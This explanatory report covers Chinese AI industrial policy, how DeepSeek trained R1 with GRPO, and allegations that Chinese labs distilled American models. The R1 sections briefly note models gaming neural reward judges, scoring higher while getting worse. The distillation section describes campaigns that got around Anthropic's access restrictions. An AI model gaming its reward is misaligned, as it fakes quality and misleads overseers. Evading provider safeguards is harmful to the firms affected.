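Governments tend to support firms that already look promising, so it is hard to tell how much the support itself helps. In two studies, overlapping teams of economists address this problem in different ways, using data on thousands of companies.

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines whether police contracts help Chinese facial recognition firms make commercial products, such as software that tracks shoppers in a store. Police forces hire these private firms to analyse footage from street cameras, which gives the firms data they could not get elsewhere. One 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province required a system able to store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. In theory, such contracts could help commercial work, because firms can reuse algorithms trained on police footage, or hinder it, because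 the contracts take up engineers' time.

The team identified 7,837 facial-recognition firms and linked them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and to the official register of new software. Police forces may pick better firms, so comparing firms with and without contracts would mislead. The researchers instead compared two groups that had both won police contracts. The first contracts of one group came from places with many surveillance cameras per head ("data-rich"), and those of the other group from places with few ("data-scarce"). At its core, the estimate is a difference between two changes:

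(data-rich firms' output after the contract − before) − (data-scarce firms' output after − before)

Both groups got the money and official connections that come with a police contract, so the difference between them should mostly reflect the footage. After three years, allowing for general trends, data-scarce firms had released about 5.8 more commercial products. Data-rich firms had released 1.9 more than that, equal to 20.2% of their output before the contract. They also made 2.9 more products for government customers than data-scarce firms, so the police work did not displace the commercial work. The two groups were on similar trends before their contracts, and the result held when the researchers left out Beijing and Shanghai or allowed for differences in firms' earlier productivity.

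This is good evidence that government data helped facial-recognition firms make more products. It is weaker evidence about quality, because the main measure is a count of registered software and the team could not observe profits. Language models are also a different case, because much of the text they learn from is on the public internet, while police footage has no private substitute. The finding may apply better to factories and hospitals, where state bodies hold data that nobody else has.

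The other study, *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), follows public money through investment funds. Most government funds invest through other funds, so the study traces their shareholdings through up to four layers to the companies that ultimately received the money. It identifies 1,863 government funds with $912 billion in total, of which $184 billion went to 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. It defines AI broadly, with keywords that include "big data" and "automation".

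Government funds chose firms with weaker records. At the time of investment, the average privately backed firm had produced three times as much AI software as the average government-backed firm. Government-backed firms then grew faster, by around 500% up to the end of 2023. Part of the difference comes from their lower starting point. A firm that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by 400% but adds more than twice as many products. Privately backed firms still had more software in total at the end of 2023.

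Of the AI firms, 4,115 received both government and private investment, and in about 71% of the cases the researchers plotted, the government invested first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the company directly than when the money had come through another fund, especially if the company had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues suggest that private investors treat a direct government stake as useful information, perhaps about which firms fit coming policy, but they accept that political connections could explain part of the pattern. Government funds were also spread more evenly across the country than private ones, and helped finance firms in poorer provinces that private funds rarely reached.

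None of this shows that the money was well spent. The researchers call their findings descriptive and say that more evidence is needed on whether the funds' results justify the cost or beat those of other policies. The study also can't show how the same firms would have done without public money. The state itself caused part of the shortage of private capital that its funds filled. Wang lists the 2018 rules that restricted the main domestic source of private funding and the 2021 crackdown on internet companies, which began with a record 18.2 billion yuan fine for Alibaba. American restrictions on investment in China drove out more capital. In 2024, venture fundraising fell to its lowest level in almost a decade.

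### How DeepSeek and Zhipu raised their money

DeepSeek built its reputation without outside investors. Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, funded the company from its founding in 2023 until the spring of 2026, well over a year after its R1 model made it famous.

DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan and valued the company at about 367.5 billion yuan before the new money. Its founder, Liang, put in 20 billion yuan. Tencent and CATL were the top outside backers, according to Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reports that the round closed in late May 2026, while Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, date it to June.

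The National AI Industry Investment Fund also took part, reportedly investing about 1 billion yuan, or 2% of the round. The company was valued at about 417.5 billion yuan including the new money, so the fund's stake was roughly 0.24%. An investment this small matters more as a political endorsement than as funding.

The state's role grew in the next round. Fan and Li report that in July DeepSeek hoped to raise at least 10 billion yuan more. Liang suspended the talks, partly out of frustration that remarks to earlier investors had spread online. The round later raised more than ten times that minimum, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. The reported state investment was about 28 times the national AI fund's reported investment in the first round.

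State shareholders cannot explain R1, because DeepSeek had hardly any at the time. State investment became substantial only after DeepSeek had proved itself and private investors had come in. Public money might still matter to later models. According to minutes of an investor meeting that Zhang describes, Liang said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all its new funding on compute. Neither Liang nor the company has confirmed the minutes.

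Zhipu had public support almost from the start. It began at Tsinghua, a public university, and much of its early business came from installing models for government bodies and state-owned companies. In March 2025, state-owned investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into it within weeks of one another, an example of cities competing for the same company. Zhipu was still making heavy losses when it went public.

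DeepSeek and Zhipu are both among China's leading developers, so companies could reach that group with or without public investors. However, DeepSeek's owner was rich enough to pay for years of research and did not need quick revenue, an advantage few start-ups have. For a company like Zhipu, the realistic alternative to state money may have been slower growth, a sale or closure, though two companies are too few to show how often that is true.

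### Idle data centres and duplicate models

The clearest waste is in data centres. Wang reports that many of those built in the boom that began in 2023 have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, and that more than 100 projects have been scrapped. A data centre costs nearly as much to own when it is a quarter full as when it is full, so each hour of computing it sells has to cover about four times the fixed cost.

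Chinese labs complain of a shortage of compute even though China has a scattering of small data centres. Training a large model takes thousands of fast chips linked in one place, which these centres cannot provide because they are small and have older chips. Many are also far from customers.

Duplicate models used up chips as well as money. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the rush to build more than a hundred similar models "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". Many companies that joined the rush have since accepted lower valuations, changed their business or closed. Across the wider industry, about 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years.

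Wang nonetheless thinks the system works for spreading a technology, even though investors do badly. Price wars made models cheap, and in the first half of 2025 customers of China's public clouds used 536.7 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as in all of 2024. DiPippo and colleagues similarly argue that in electric cars, batteries and solar equipment, the local competition that produced duplication also made Chinese firms fast and cheap.

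That defence is less convincing for frontier models than for cars. When an electric-car firm fails, its suppliers, factories and trained workers remain available to the survivors. When a model developer fails, its engineers can also work for other firms, but the computing time it spent on a near-copy of someone else's model is lost. Export controls make that loss worse because Chinese developers can't easily buy more of the best chips. Beijing has more reason to limit duplication in model training than it had in car making, but its habit of spreading compute across many cities makes this harder.

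Research on the wider economy also finds substantial costs. DiPippo and colleagues cite an IMF study which estimates that industrial policy lowered China's productivity by about 1.2% and its output by up to 2%, because money went to the wrong places. Other economists found that more productive Chinese firms were less likely to receive subsidies, and that subsidized firms often did not become more productive afterwards. According to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, subsidies explain around 60% of the global market share gained by expanding Chinese firms, compared with 22% for expanding firms in general. The subsidies did not bring significant gains in productivity or profit.

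Xi has called for an end to "disorderly" price competition, and the planning commission has tightened approval for new data centres. Wang reports that these measures have had little effect so far. Tighter central control also has drawbacks. Research cited by DiPippo and colleagues finds that centralisation under Xi made local governments more obedient but reduced the local experiments that had helped policy to adapt. Boullenois and colleagues already see strain in falling corporate profits, weaker private investment and slower growth of research spending in key sectors.

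### Universities, engineers and electricity

The state may help AI mostly in indirect ways that a tally of its funds and shareholdings would miss, through public universities, a large supply of engineers, plentiful electricity and a protected home market. Chan and colleagues, who expect policy to speed up China's progress, name support for research and talent ahead of subsidised compute. China's share of the world's spending on research and development, public and private, rose from 4% in 2000 to 26% in 2023. DiPippo and colleagues conclude that policy has been better at increasing such inputs than at directing them to the best uses.

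DeepSeek supports this view. It has almost no state shareholders, but it appears to depend heavily on state-funded education. Liang studied at Zhejiang University, which is public, and has described a staff made up largely of recent graduates from leading Chinese universities.

The two studies of AI firms could not have detected this kind of help, because they compare Chinese firms with one another, and those firms all draw on much the same universities and power grid. Measuring it would mean comparing countries, which differ in too many other ways to give a clear answer.

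Universities and power stations are weak evidence that AI policy in particular has worked, though. China expanded both for the sake of the whole economy, mostly before the 2017 AI plan, and would have done so without it. They are also not enough to produce leading AI developers, since several rich countries with good public universities and reliable electricity have no developer near the frontier. China also had large internet companies that could train and pay AI researchers, and founders willing to bet on general models before the state's AI funds existed. Foreign venture capital, which has since left, largely funded the growth of those companies.

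## How does a lab reproduce a model whose recipe is secret?

A company with engineers, capital and electricity can train a large model, but a follower still has to work out how a rival made a better one, by putting a method together from outside sources and then testing it.

### How knowledge reaches a follower

Published papers are the broadest channel. In a 2017 paper, OpenAI researchers described PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that labs later used widely on language models. DeepSeek's method is a simplified version of PPO.

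Open weights can save a lab from designing a model from scratch. In 2023, several Chinese developers adopted the architecture of Meta's Llama and trained new weights on their own data. One was 01.AI, a Beijing start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. Outside developers found that its Yi-34B model used Llama's design with two components renamed.

By early 2026, labs preferred to start from Chinese models. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, published in the newsletter AI Proem, cites insiders who said that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 are based on DeepSeek's V3 models, and that some teams would rather wait for DeepSeek's next release than run their own pre-training experiments. These claims are unverified, and the first probably refers to V3's design more than its weights, since Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 by continuing from its own earlier base model with about 15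 trillion more tokens.

Researchers who change labs bring knowledge that never reaches a paper, including which experiments failed. Yao Shunyu worked at OpenAI before joining Tencent as a principal AI researcher. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, co-wrote the first paper on Zhipu's GLM models as a student of Zhipu's founder, according to *Towards Long-Horizon Tasks*, a Zhipu talk on Conffab. This movement is limited because most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, according to Epoch AI.

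Some people also steal secrets. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI supercomputers. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

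Even without a leak, a follower can study what a product does and learn a lot just from the news that something works. At a Beijing event in January 2026, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Yao said that pre-training is very hard, but that once somebody has proved it can be done, Chinese teams are confident of working it out within months. He said they are less willing to take on long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows whether an approach will succeed. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

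### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version to ChatGPT users the same day. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement, said the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. According to OpenAI, the resulting skills included noticing mistakes, splitting hard steps into simpler ones and changing approach when stuck.

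OpenAI also reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students, with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Its score rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. OpenAI included a few full chains of thought from the early version as examples.

OpenAI did not describe the algorithm it used to train o1, the training problems or the way it scored the model's attempts. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the full version.

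Other labs now knew which kind of training worked and roughly what success looked like. The main puzzle was how OpenAI had scored the model's work during training. It could have trained a second model to judge every step of the reasoning, searched through many possible next steps, or just checked the final answer. DeepSeek tried a step-by-step judge and a search method but abandoned both, according to the January 2025 version of its R1 paper.

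### The R1-Zero experiment

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that checking the final answer was enough to train a model to reason. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token. It skipped the usual next stage, training on examples of good answers, because human solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that make long reasoning work. The prompt asked only for reasoning followed by an answer.

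A program then scored each attempt. A math answer earned 1 if it matched the known solution and 0 otherwise. For coding problems, the program ran the model's code against a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for marking its reasoning as separate from its answer. The team left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them.

They did not use a neural network to score answers to these problems, because a model in training tends to find answers that score well without being good. They saw this happen when they used one to score helpfulness. The scores rose while the model got worse at competitive programming.

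To turn scores into learning, the team used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and the software compares the reward *r* of each answer with those of the whole group:

advantage = (*r* − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment and penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns only from questions it gets right sometimes but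 not always.

PPO does the same job but uses an extra model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. GRPO saves memory and compute by using the group average instead. In a test on a smaller model, carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO, which suggests that GRPO made this training more efficient but was not essential to it.

DeepSeek introduced the GRPO algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before OpenAI announced o1, and used it to raise a small model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. GRPO was also part of the company's regular training process, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. When o1 appeared, DeepSeek already had a suitable algorithm and engineers who knew how to use it.

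They now applied it on a far larger scale. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, more than five million in total. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer without any instruction to do so, and late in training it began to use the word "wait" much more often as it rechecked its work. Guo and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model already had the potential to reason, and that bringing it out took hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute.

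### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. The team made a usable product in four stages:

1. They collected R1-Zero's correct solutions to several thousand problems, had people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a readable style, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them.
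2. They ran reinforcement learning again with rewards that a program could check, and added a reward for keeping to one language.
3. They had the resulting model write many more solutions and kept the correct ones. They combined about 600,000 of these with 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained another fresh copy of the base model on the mixture.
4. They finished with more reinforcement learning, using checkable rewards for mathematics and code and neural judges for helpfulness and safety. The judges' scores counted only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use encouraged the model to game them.

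These stages improved usability much more than reasoning. The AIME score fell to 59.0% after the first stage and ended at 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero's. On a test of following exact instructions, the final model scored 83.3%, compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The table compares it with the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
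|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider (editing code in several languages) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

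R1 matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, where DeepSeek had many questions with checkable answers. It was clearly behind on science, factual recall and one of the two tests of practical coding. The o1 figures come from OpenAI's own reports, because DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some test questions may also have entered the training data in reworded form. But R1's mathematical ability was real, since it also scored 78.8% on a 2024 Chinese mathematics contest held after the base model's training data ended, ahead of the 67.6% scored by OpenAI's smaller o1-mini.

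### What the $294,000 left out

Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025, and its supplementary material listed the cost of training R1 as $294,000. This covers 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, the later training took 41,000, and preparing training examples took 5,000.

The figure for R1 leaves out the base model, which cost about $6 million more, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It also leaves out trial runs of a 30-billion-parameter model on older chips, and any spending on salaries or failed approaches. Including the base model brings the reported cost to about $6.3 million, and the R1 work is less than 5% of that.

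R1 was probably cheaper to train than o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1, including its base model, took about a tenth as much computation, though its figure for o1 is a guess based on the assumption that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. A rival without a strong base model could not have trained a model like R1 for $294,000.

### Coding agents

DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on practical software work because each attempt took so long to check. Followers targeted this kind of work next. A coding agent is a model that reads a project's files, edits them, runs the program and reacts to the errors, sometimes over hundreds of steps.

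METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* offers one way to date when a lab's models reach a given level of ability. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model's chance of success falls to one half. This "time horizon" measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model runs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of a little under an hour. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking reached about the same level in November 2025, more than eight months later. GPT-5, released in August, already had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. The estimates have wide margins of error, and METR depends on outside companies to run open-weight models, so a badly configured service could lower a Chinese model's score.

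louismegatron, a forum writer who analysed METR's data, argues that Chinese models could equal the best American ones of 2025 just by trying each task twice, and would still cost less. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, then its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a model with a 50% chance would reach 75% in two attempts. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and they are not. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. A second attempt would help only with the remaining third. The user also needs some way to tell which attempt worked.

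Other tests suggest the delay was shorter in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April. A forum exchange titled *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* compares their results from Artificial Analysis. Claude scored 46% and Kimi 44% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of long tasks at a computer's command line, and Kimi was slightly ahead on the firm's overall index. Arena ranks models for web development by having people choose between two results without knowing which model made each. In late April, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 had 1,534 points on that ranking and Claude had 1,548, which means voters would prefer Claude's page about 52% of the time.

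Those results put the delay at about two months, but they count from one public release to the next. One participant in the forum exchange objects that Anthropic already had a stronger model, Mythos, in internal use in February, while Moonshot had probably finished K2.6 only weeks before releasing it, which would make the real gap about six months. Arena's voters also judge web pages, which take much less sustained work than the longest METR tasks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 led Claude Fable 5 at the top of Arena's web development ranking in July, but trailed it on most of the benchmarks that Moonshot published.

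Zhipu's Tang Jie has described how his company improved its model's coding. Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025 as a combined model for reasoning, coding and agent work. When users asked it to build a complete game in the style of *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single request, the result was full of bugs. Zhipu then collected a large number of programming environments, in which a model can write and run code and a program can check the outcome. It used them for reinforcement learning, along with some example solutions, and the model's scores on software tests improved. The principle was the same as in R1-Zero, but a working environment is much harder to build than a list of mathematics questions with answers.

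### Where the months go

The delay between a leader's release and a follower's has four parts: learning that something works, finding out how, building the training environments, and training the model. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after OpenAI announced o1. The reported reinforcement-learning runs for R1-Zero and R1 lasted 198 and 80 hours, less than 12 days together, so they account for only a small part of the delay.

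A follower can learn that something works almost as soon as a product is public, but a leader can delay this by keeping a new model to itself for months.

DeepSeek worked out a method quickly because it had developed GRPO before needing it. Labs also save time and chips by testing on small models. DeepSeek's test model had 30 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen team used one with only 1.8 billion, according to its technical lead, Lin Junyang. After DeepSeek published its method, other labs could skip much of the search for one, which is the stage that publication shortens most.

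How a lab builds a training environment depends on the skill it wants to teach. For R1, DeepSeek gathered 26,000 mathematics questions, many from exams and competitions, with answers that a program could compare with the model's. For bug-fixing, it needed a broken program, a description of the fault and tests that would pass only after a correct repair.

Some labs can reportedly buy part of this material. An American lab might pay about $10 million for a dataset with one or two months of exclusive use, and Chinese labs could later buy some of it for $1–2 million. AI Proem reports these figures from conversations with insiders and has not verified them. If the figures are right, part of the delay is the exclusivity period. A follower with more money could avoid the wait by commissioning its own data, but it would first have to know what data it needs.

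Training takes longest when a lab needs a new base model. DeepSeek developed V3 for other reasons and released it in December 2024, so R1 did not have to wait for a separate pre-training run. A lab can also save time by building on another company's open weights. More chips shorten a training run too, up to a point.

Reinforcement learning on long tasks is harder to speed up because an agent gives no final result until it finishes the task. If a task takes two hours, extra chips allow more attempts at once but don't shorten each attempt. With GLM-5, Zhipu introduced a system that runs parts of this training asynchronously to shorten each round. As agents take on longer tasks, waiting for results will probably make up more of the delay.

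## How much do Chinese models owe to the outputs of American ones?

A follower that can query the finished model can shorten some of these stages by training its own model to imitate the answers, which serve as examples of good work. American companies and officials accuse Chinese labs of doing this on a huge scale. Beijing rejects the accusations, and several researchers who train models think Washington exaggerates how much the answers helped.

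### How distillation works

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the model being trained the student. Distillation starts with choosing questions, often around a million of them. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, says in *How distillation is used today* that finding good questions is now often the hardest part. For agent work, each question may also need a working environment in which a program can check the result.

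The lab then sends the questions to the teacher and stores the replies. It wants the teacher's reasoning as well as its final answers, because a student trained only on final answers learns little about how to reach them. OpenAI hid its models' full reasoning from users, and Google later did the same.

Next, the lab filters the replies. A program can check mathematical answers and run code, and the lab can ask for several answers to each question and keep the best. The Reuters review of Chinese documents that AsiaOne carried includes a small example from a November 2024 paper, in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

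The student learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time, with the same −log *p* penalty as in pre-training. It picks up the teacher's habits along with its skills. Lambert thinks this is why some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude.

A lab can also use the teacher as a judge. The student writes an answer, the teacher scores it against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is useful for tasks such as report writing, which a program cannot easily mark. But every attempt requires a call to the teacher, and R1-Zero made more than five million attempts in training. A lab can save money by collecting a modest number of the teacher's scores and training its own judge to imitate them.

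### Answers and probabilities

The original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, uses the teacher's internal probabilities instead of its written answers. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, "Sydney" 0.08 and "Melbourne" 0.02. If the student sees only the written answer, its penalty is

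−log *s*(Canberra)

where *s* is the probability that the student gives to a word. If it sees the teacher's probabilities, its penalty is

−[0.90 log *s*(Canberra) + 0.08 log *s*(Sydney) + 0.02 log *s*(Melbourne)]

The second penalty also teaches the student which wrong answers are nearly right, so it learns more from each token.

An outsider can't distill a closed American model in the strict sense because the companies don't give users the full probabilities, which anyone can compute for an open-weight model after downloading it. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" is a better name for training on a closed model's answers, and Epoch AI also calls the looser use of "distillation" inaccurate. But the looser use is now standard and is the one that matters in the dispute between Washington and Beijing.

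### What American companies allege

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking hidden reasoning from its models around the time R1 came out. In a February 2026 memo to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. The committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, said that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek", according to the Taipei Times (2026). Google has reported a distillation attempt involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, as Lawfare notes.

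Anthropic has given the most detailed figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and the model's reply, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million, made between 22 April and 5 June, to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The two figures total more than 44.8 million exchanges.

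| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the questions were about |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, safe replies on topics that China censors |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding agents and the use of software tools |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering and agents |

The last entry comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China and says all four companies got around its restrictions.

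Anthropic says it traced the three earlier campaigns with high confidence, partly from technical data about the requests. It described its methods but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. It also competes with these companies, and it used the February disclosure to argue for export controls. Still, some details are hard to explain as ordinary customer use. Anthropic was watching MiniMax's campaign when it released a new Claude model, and it says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

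### What Washington alleges

A White House memo of 23 April 2026 accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. In July, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that Fable had come out only about two weeks before K3, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record (Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence. The timing makes it very unlikely that Fable played a large part in K3, and Lambert thinks it probably had no effect as a teacher model. But the timing does not rebut the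 charge that Moonshot learned from earlier Claude models.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory, AA26-251A, accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (WaterISAC, *Joint Advisory*, 2026). The agencies' central claim is that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*).

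The agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Fable 5. They say that by mid-2026 Zhipu had collected billions of tokens of output from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus. They also allege that DeepSeek used a dozen models from four American companies. CyberScoop presents these as sources of training data for R1 and a later model, but one of them, xAI's Grok 4, came out about six months after R1, so it can't have been a source for the original R1.

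The agencies are more cautious about the Chinese state's role. They write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* contrasts this phrase with the detail of the other charges. According to CyberScoop, the agencies believe Beijing tacitly encourages distillation but does not direct it. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions.

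Researchers led by a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested what several Chinese models had learned about their own identity. Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its maker, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. This is weak evidence of deliberate distillation, because the web is full of text written by ChatGPT and Claude, and a model can absorb it in pre-training. Other researchers compare the words that different models overuse, and their results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give such evidence, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

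### How China replied

China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded to the advisory the next day. She had not read the reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, accused the United States of double standards and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The spokesperson also said that American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models.

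American companies do distil Chinese models. Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of post-training for its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Washington complains about the same technique, but Moonshot published Kimi's weights and allows this use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. The ministry is right that distillation is ordinary, but its reply does not address whether Chinese labs had permission.

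Chinese officials have been a little more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned them that some collection of American models' outputs for distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official cited by AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where there had been theft, but made no firm commitment.

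### What the law covers

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and it is common outside China too. The clearest breach is of contract, when a user agrees to terms that forbid training competing models on a provider's outputs and then does so, but providers have rarely acted on this. Lambert recalls that American academics and open-model developers worried about such terms in 2022 and 2023. The worry faded in 2024, and no provider took action against the smaller developers.

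Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation. The rules apply to chips, and a lab that buys a model's answers does not acquire any chips by doing so. According to Just Security, Washington could still punish the companies under existing law with trade blacklists and financial sanctions.

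American AI companies are in an awkward position here because authors, artists and publishers are suing several of them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

### How much text is involved?

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value, so Epoch AI converted MiniMax's total into tokens. It took 10 million exchanges as a minimum and assumed 10,000 tokens in each, which gives 100 billion. Dividing that total by all 13 million exchanges that Anthropic reported gives about 7,700 tokens each. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates 150 to 400 billion for MiniMax and Moonshot combined.

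At 7,700 to 10,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would hold about 1.2 to 1.5 billion tokens. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of R1's outputs to train smaller models, in 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each. The Olmo 3 team used 20 billion tokens at the same stage, and Lambert thinks ten times that would be reasonable. So MiniMax collected enough to supply this stage of training several times over, while DeepSeek collected about a third of what it used to train its own smaller models.

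Lambert expected the effect on DeepSeek's V4 model to be negligible. Even if DeepSeek had used all of its exchanges to grade answers, they would have covered only about 3% of the attempts that R1-Zero made. He thought DeepSeek was more likely to have used the exchanges to help create an internal judge or to run a small experiment.

These estimates could be too high or too low. They could be too high because a coding agent usually resends the whole conversation with each request, so a token count can include the same text many times, and filtering removes some of the remaining text. They could be too low because Anthropic can count only what it detected on its own systems, and the September advisory alleges that DeepSeek also used Gemini, GPT and Grok.

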